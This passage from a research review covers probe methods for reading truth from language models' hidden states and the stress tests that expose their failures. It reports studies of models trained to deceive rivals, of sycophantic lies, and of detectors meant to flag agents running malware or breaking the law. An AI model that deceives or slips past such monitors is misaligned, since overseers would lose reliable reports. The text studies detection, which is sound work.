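For example, if the best AUROC were 0.90, the chosen layer would be the first to reach 0.88. This rule doesn't require answers to hard questions, unlike picking the layer by test accuracy, as many studies do.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, which is the floor, and a probe for correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, scored 0.79 and closed 75% of the gap. When the training questions covered all difficulties, it closed 89%. Success varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the test on Mamba, a language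 model with a different architecture, and probes again exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on Bob's hard questions.

The results were less favourable to label-free probes. These probes need no answers, so in principle they can train on the hard questions themselves. CCS closed 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it trained on everything, and PCA fell from 54% to 36%. Their one advantage was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the questions for Mistral 7B came in ten or more styles, the share of the gap it closed fell from 67% to about zero, while the supervised probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every question with "Is the statement factually correct?" recovered much of what CCS had lost.

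With a related method, a user can learn that an answer deserves distrust, but not what the right answer is. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new question were from that pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These questions are hard only compared with others in the same dataset, since anyone can look up a small town or add two large numbers. The fine-tuning also trained the models on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made the truth easier to find in their hidden states. Nobody could train a model this way on questions without known answers. Bob's errors follow crude rules that no thoughtful person would believe, so the test provides little evidence about probes that end up predicting what a careful human judge thinks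 rather than what is true.

### What easy questions leave open

On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe trained on them could therefore detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

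A probe trained on allies' questions alone cannot distinguish the true bit from the answer the game prescribes. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is one minus its AUROC for the truth. In Gemma 2 models with nine billion parameters that learned through rewards to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, ranking the rivals' questions almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both allies' and rivals' questions scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained the information. This probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for part of the difference.

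One comparison poses a particular problem for easy-to-hard transfer. Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to deceive and applied two probes, one trained under the same instruction and one under a different one. Both scored perfectly on new questions from allies, but on the rivals' questions one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. No test on honest, checkable answers would have shown which probe to trust, and adding deceptive cases to the training data requires knowing the truth about them. However, the game is very simple. The bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probes may only have read a stored copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the tested versions deceived reliably.

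Results on more varied material are mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The probes transferred well from one kind to another but did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. On questions people misjudge, these lies are among the errors a probe most needs to catch. Transfer was better in models without assistant training, which suggests that this training moves sycophancy away from the direction that the other kinds share.

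Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a separate probe for each of several tasks. They report that most pairs of probes had nearly unrelated directions, that probes transferred between tasks only when their directions were aligned, and that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the transfer problem. They counted a pair as "near-orthogonal" if its cosine was below 0.5, which is a generous threshold because random directions in thousands of dimensions have cosines close to zero. Some of these pairs may therefore share more than the title implies.

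Difficulty can also change which layers hold the information. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts becomes readable in early to middle layers, while the truth of arithmetic and counting statements becomes readable much later. A rule that picks the earliest layer that works well on easy questions could therefore pick one where the model has not yet computed the answer to a hard question. The rule did well on the quirky models, but the easy and hard questions in that test were of the same type.

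"Hard" can mean hard for people or hard for models, and the two need not agree. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models performed on them, without using human opinions of difficulty. Neither easy nor hard training data brought consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty. This is a reason for caution about training on one level of difficulty, but elicitation needs hard questions that people cannot answer and the model can. When most models get a question wrong, there may be no knowledge to elicit.

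### Forecasts, where the answer arrives later

With forecasts, researchers don't need to choose artificially hard questions, because nobody knows the answers when the model responds. Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 written from news articles, all about events in 2024 after the models' training data ended. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without written reasoning.

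They asked each forecaster for probabilities on groups of related questions and measured how far the answers broke ten rules of probability. Once the outcomes were known, they computed each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probability and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't". Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores across forecasters. A high correlation means that forecasters who broke the rule more tended to be less accurate.

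| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases have equal probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A claim is no more probable than what it entails | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" lies in its permitted range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" lies in its permitted range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
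| p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| p(A) · p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| p(A) is the average of p(A given B) and p(A given not B), weighted by p(B) and p(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Negation consistency, the rule that CCS depends on, predicted accuracy on market questions, but its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign on news questions. The rules for conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best on both, possibly because they are harder to satisfy without thinking about the events. For example, answering 50% every time satisfies the rules for negation and paraphrase but not p(A) · p(B given A) = p(A and B). With a different measure of violations, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

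The correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and they may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. General ability does not seem to explain them fully, because the models' error rates on MMLU's college-level questions had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Even so, a correlation across forecasters helps people decide which model to trust, but it doesn't help them find which of that model's answers are wrong.

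Paleka and colleagues also tested whether enforcing consistency improves forecasts. They asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest set of probabilities that obeyed a chosen rule. This made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. It seems that violations can indicate a poor forecaster, but removing them doesn't make it a good one. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to reduce violations could become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and counting violations would then no longer help identify poor forecasters.

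Forecasts also differ from latent knowledge because the event has not happened when the model answers, so its hidden states cannot contain the outcome. The test measures how well a model weighs evidence, while a question about a diamond in a vault has an answer that the model may already have worked out. The outcomes in this test also arrived within months. For longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Researchers can already score a model on these checks, but they must wait for the events to learn whether the scores predicted its accuracy.

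## Stress tests for use without an answer key

Forecasts can eventually be checked, but someone who needs an answer now has to hope that a method that did well on a benchmark will also do well on their own questions. Canavan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks make this look safer than it is. In most of them, correctness is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every example has a definite answer that the model can work out. Real sets of claims that nobody can check may have none of these properties.

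In February 2026 they tested a range of methods on datasets that each lack one of the three.

| Property removed | Data | What the method should do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth stands out most | Pairs of GSM8K solutions with a distraction added | Pick the correct solution |
| Truth stands out most | Statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site | Judge accuracy, not political leaning |
| Truth stands out most | Comments on news sites | Judge sexual explicitness, not toxicity |
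| Balanced data | GSM8K solutions, from 0% to 100% of them correct | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Balanced data | Sequences of ten shell commands, with 50%, 99% or 100% safe | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
| Every question has an answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with political value judgements | Be confident only about the mathematics |

The methods could use unlabelled examples of the task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a Llama 3.1 model without assistant training. The tests with distractions and unbalanced mathematics used the version with eight billion parameters, the value judgements used the one with 70 billion, and the shell commands used both. Neither model could reason in writing before it answered.

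Some methods prompted the model with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with labels from the bootstrapping procedure that Shrivastava and colleagues had tested. The label-free probes were CCS and PCA on contrast pairs. The easy-to-hard method was a supervised probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another. For comparison, the researchers also gave prompts and probes the correct labels for the task itself. They used an answer key to choose each label-free probe's direction and to find the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K, which they then used for the tests. Even these tests therefore somewhat favour label-free probes.

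### Features that stand out more than truth

In the first test, the prompt included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense mostly lowered it by less than 2. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* had already shown that a character's opinion can mislead label-free probes. The new result extends this finding to prompting and easy-to-hard probes.

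Part of the drop may have occurred because the prompt changed what the model took to be correct, rather than because elicitation failed. A model that has to judge a calculation at a glance has some reason to defer to a professor. The political statements avoid this problem because the prompt includes nobody's opinion. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, most methods still sorted by leaning, including the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on number comparisons with no political content. On the news comments, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

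Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient. But they infer salience from the results, so their explanation does not predict which feature the methods will follow on new data. A small model may also have learned little about whether an obscure political statement is accurate, in which case the statement's political leaning would be easiest to detect.

Free-form claims can contain more distractions that mislead a probe. Suppose an investigator asks a model why a bridge collapsed and mentions that the chief inspector blames a corroded cable. If a probe scores the corrosion explanation highest, the score may reflect the inspector's opinion, much as the methods' results reflected the professor's. Candidate explanations also differ in length, tone and technical vocabulary, whereas "yes" and "no" attached to the same sentence do not.

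Supervised probes have similar trouble with short free-form answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models answer factual questions in one sentence, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier lie detectors they tested on Llama 3.3 70B separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

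Further tests examined what the detectors were tracking. In one, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. Eight of nine detectors scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on such questions, which means they mostly rated the answers that followed instructions as true. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts together with questions where the instructions required the wrong answer, so that it could not succeed by detecting obedience or probable wording. This probe scored 0.98 on the characters' answers.

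This remedy works only for distractions somebody has thought of. On the newer Gemma 4, one detector was almost perfect on all three tests for known distractions but scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction. Some other feature must have caused the errors. The labels came from facts that the models state correctly as ordinary assistants, so the study also does not show how its probe would do on questions that people get wrong.

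### Mostly true or mostly false data

Unbalanced data cause a problem for CCS before training even starts, because of the way it normalises hidden states. Suppose that, along one direction, every true text has the value 1 and every false text the value −1. Let q be the share of claims in the training data that are correct. The "yes" texts then have an average of 2q − 1, which the method subtracts from each of them. A correct claim's "yes" text ends up at 2(1 − q) and an incorrect claim's at −2q, and the "no" texts get the opposite values. The variance that truth contributes is

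q · (2(1 − q))² + (1 − q) · (2q)² = 4q(1 − q)

| Share of correct claims | "Yes" text of a correct claim | "Yes" text of an incorrect claim | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | none in the data | 0 |

When 99% of the claims are correct, truth has only a twenty-fifth of the variance it has in balanced data, so other features are more likely to stand out. The confidence term doesn't help much, because it rewards a direction that scores most pairs far from zero, and the truth direction does so for only one pair in a hundred.

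The results on GSM8K only partly fit this arithmetic. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well or better, though the formula predicts the same loss of information. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. It may be because wrong solutions vary in how wrong they look, while correct ones are more alike, so some variation related to truth would survive the subtraction.

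The shell-command test is closer to a practical use. The safe sequences show an AI agent working on an assigned task, and the malicious ones end with the agent downloading and running a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It never used that training set, so the set's balance could not affect it. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 there with balanced data.

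The label-free methods did not perform well even on balanced data. In a summary of the study, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length, so the effect of imbalance is hard to isolate here. A weaker model also wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could have separated the two groups partly by the quality of the commands rather than by malice.

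An AUROC of 0.87 is also less useful than it sounds when malicious sequences are rare. Suppose the scores of malicious and safe sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious. A cutoff that catches eight of the ten would also flag about 220 safe ones.

Imbalanced training data can help a probe trained with labels. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares balanced training sets with sets that add many negative examples to a few positive ones. With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. With 50 to 150 positive examples, they made almost no difference. A supervised probe benefits because the labels identify the few positive examples. Without labels, those examples are hard to find because they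 contribute little of the variation in the data.

If a model proposes twenty incompatible explanations for the bridge collapse and one is right, q is 0.05 and truth contributes only 19% as much variance as it would in balanced data. If none is right, truth does not vary across the list, but the method still returns a ranking. The investigator cannot balance the list without knowing which explanations are right. Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data with a weak classifier's labels, but they point out that a distracting feature could also distort those labels.

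### Questions without an answer

The third difficulty concerns claims on which a method should not take sides. A good method would give correct GSM8K solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

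where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for those on political claims, and X for an equal mixture of the two, while μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. The measure is near 1 when the political scores cluster around the average for mathematics, and 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 0.6. Even at 0.6, the political scores would be about 82% as widely spread as the mathematical ones if the two averages were equal.

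The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics, which makes the last term of Var(X) large. Bootstrapping classified the mathematics well but eventually classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did well after training with a target of 0.5 for value judgements, so the hidden states contained enough information to distinguish value judgements from other claims. But the researchers had labelled the value judgements in this probe's training data.

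The CCS loss causes part of the overconfidence. When a question has no answer, the probe should output 0.5 for both "yes" and "no", but the confidence term penalises that output and pushes the probe towards one of the two answers.

The same problem affects statements about things that do not exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models on claims about invented cities, medicines and words, such as the claim that Staakess is in Marbate. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these claims as true or false, even though they had been given a way to abstain. A probe trained on examples labelled "true", "false" and "neither" was much more accurate and transferred better between subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that a low truth score does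 not necessarily mean the model represents a claim as false.

Even with a third label, it is unclear which cases "neither" should cover. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared three kinds of question: those that lack a necessary fact, those whose answer is missing from an accompanying passage, and those that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Supervised probes transferred well between datasets of the first kind (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97) and between datasets of the second (0.77 to 0.90). But a probe trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer performed close to chance on one set of mathematics problems with missing information. It remains unclear whether models represent these cases separately, because the difference shrank in some models after the researchers removed cues from the wording.

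If people label a question "unanswerable" because no human knows the answer, a probe trained on these labels may learn to abstain on questions where the model might know more than people do. The right label depends on what the model knows, which is what the probe is supposed to find out.

A longer answer can mix all these cases. A report on the bridge might state that a cable had corroded, that the city had spent too little on maintenance, and that nobody could have foreseen the collapse. The first claim is factual, the second depends on a standard, and the third may have no definite answer. A method that assigns all three the same confidence makes the judgement about spending look as well established as the corrosion.

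### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first was to add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, in the hope that at least some of them would track truth. In the label-free version, each probe labels the training set in turn and gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This keeps probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out.

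Such a vote picks up what the probes have in common, which may be political leaning. Unlike the other methods, ensembles of PCA directions did not sort the PolitiFact statements by leaning, but they still tracked toxicity on the news comments. Rescaling the probes so that their scores varied equally made the ensembles worse on the test with the professor. Cluster-Norm, the clustering method of Laurito and colleagues, did not appreciably improve results on that test either.

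The second remedy was to mix label-free training with easy labels. In one version, a probe minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. In another, the easy labels set the weights of an ensemble. For a probe with an AUROC of a on the comparisons, the weight is proportional to

exp((a − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. In an ensemble of 128 probes, if one were at 0.9 and the rest at 0.5, that one would have 30% of the total weight, and the others together could still outweigh it. Number comparisons also contain no cases where truth and political leaning disagree, so good performance on them does not show whether a probe tracks truth or political leaning. These combinations sometimes did better than the older methods, but none was reliable across the three difficulties.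 On the mixture of mathematics and politics, an ensemble weighted by the easy labels ranked the mathematical solutions poorly.

These results don't show that every method would fail. All the tasks call for true-false judgements, so applying the results to free-form claims is an extrapolation. Some of the data are artificial, since few people would mix school mathematics with political opinions. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, consistency rules richer than those in CCS and bootstrapping, or models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. They also left out Internal Coherence Maximization itself, which, as Anthropic notes, does not work with long inputs because its prompts need many examples. Both Llama models date from 2024, and a current model that reasons before answering might do better on some of the tasks. No direct reply or replication seems to have appeared by December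 2026, although the later studies of lie detectors and unanswerable questions found related failures with other models and data.

### Why a failure would go unnoticed

The researchers found these failures by comparing the methods' answers with an answer key. Without one, a user could check the training loss, the consistency of the answers, the agreement between methods and the accuracy on easy questions. All four can look good even when a method has found the wrong feature. A probe that sorts political statements by leaning can give a statement and its negation opposite scores, with high confidence. Several methods may agree because they all pick up the same feature, as happened with the PolitiFact statements. A method can also do well on ordinary GSM8K problems yet fail when the prompt includes a professor's opinion.

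A rising probe score can also make a user more confident in a wrong answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were right, then kept the probe fixed as the conversation continued. When a user asked a trivia question again and the model repeated its wrong answer, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions. Four other models did not show this pattern on new questions, so a user can't assume that a given model will show it or that it won't.

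Retraining the probe for each new use adds another source of error. In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu tried 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive. A probe trained once, under a different instruction, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 for the truth on rivals' questions across all 14 wordings, while probes retrained for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A user who saw only the retrained probes' results might wrongly conclude that some wordings had made the model hide the truth.

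Checks with known answers can reveal such errors if they include cases where the truth and the suspected distraction would lead to different answers. But the user has to suspect the right distraction, and the cases have to resemble the questions that matter. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If a detector sorts the records by length instead of legality, it will still produce a list of suspicious cases. Reviewers may clear the false alarms, but nobody will look at the violations it rated as safe.
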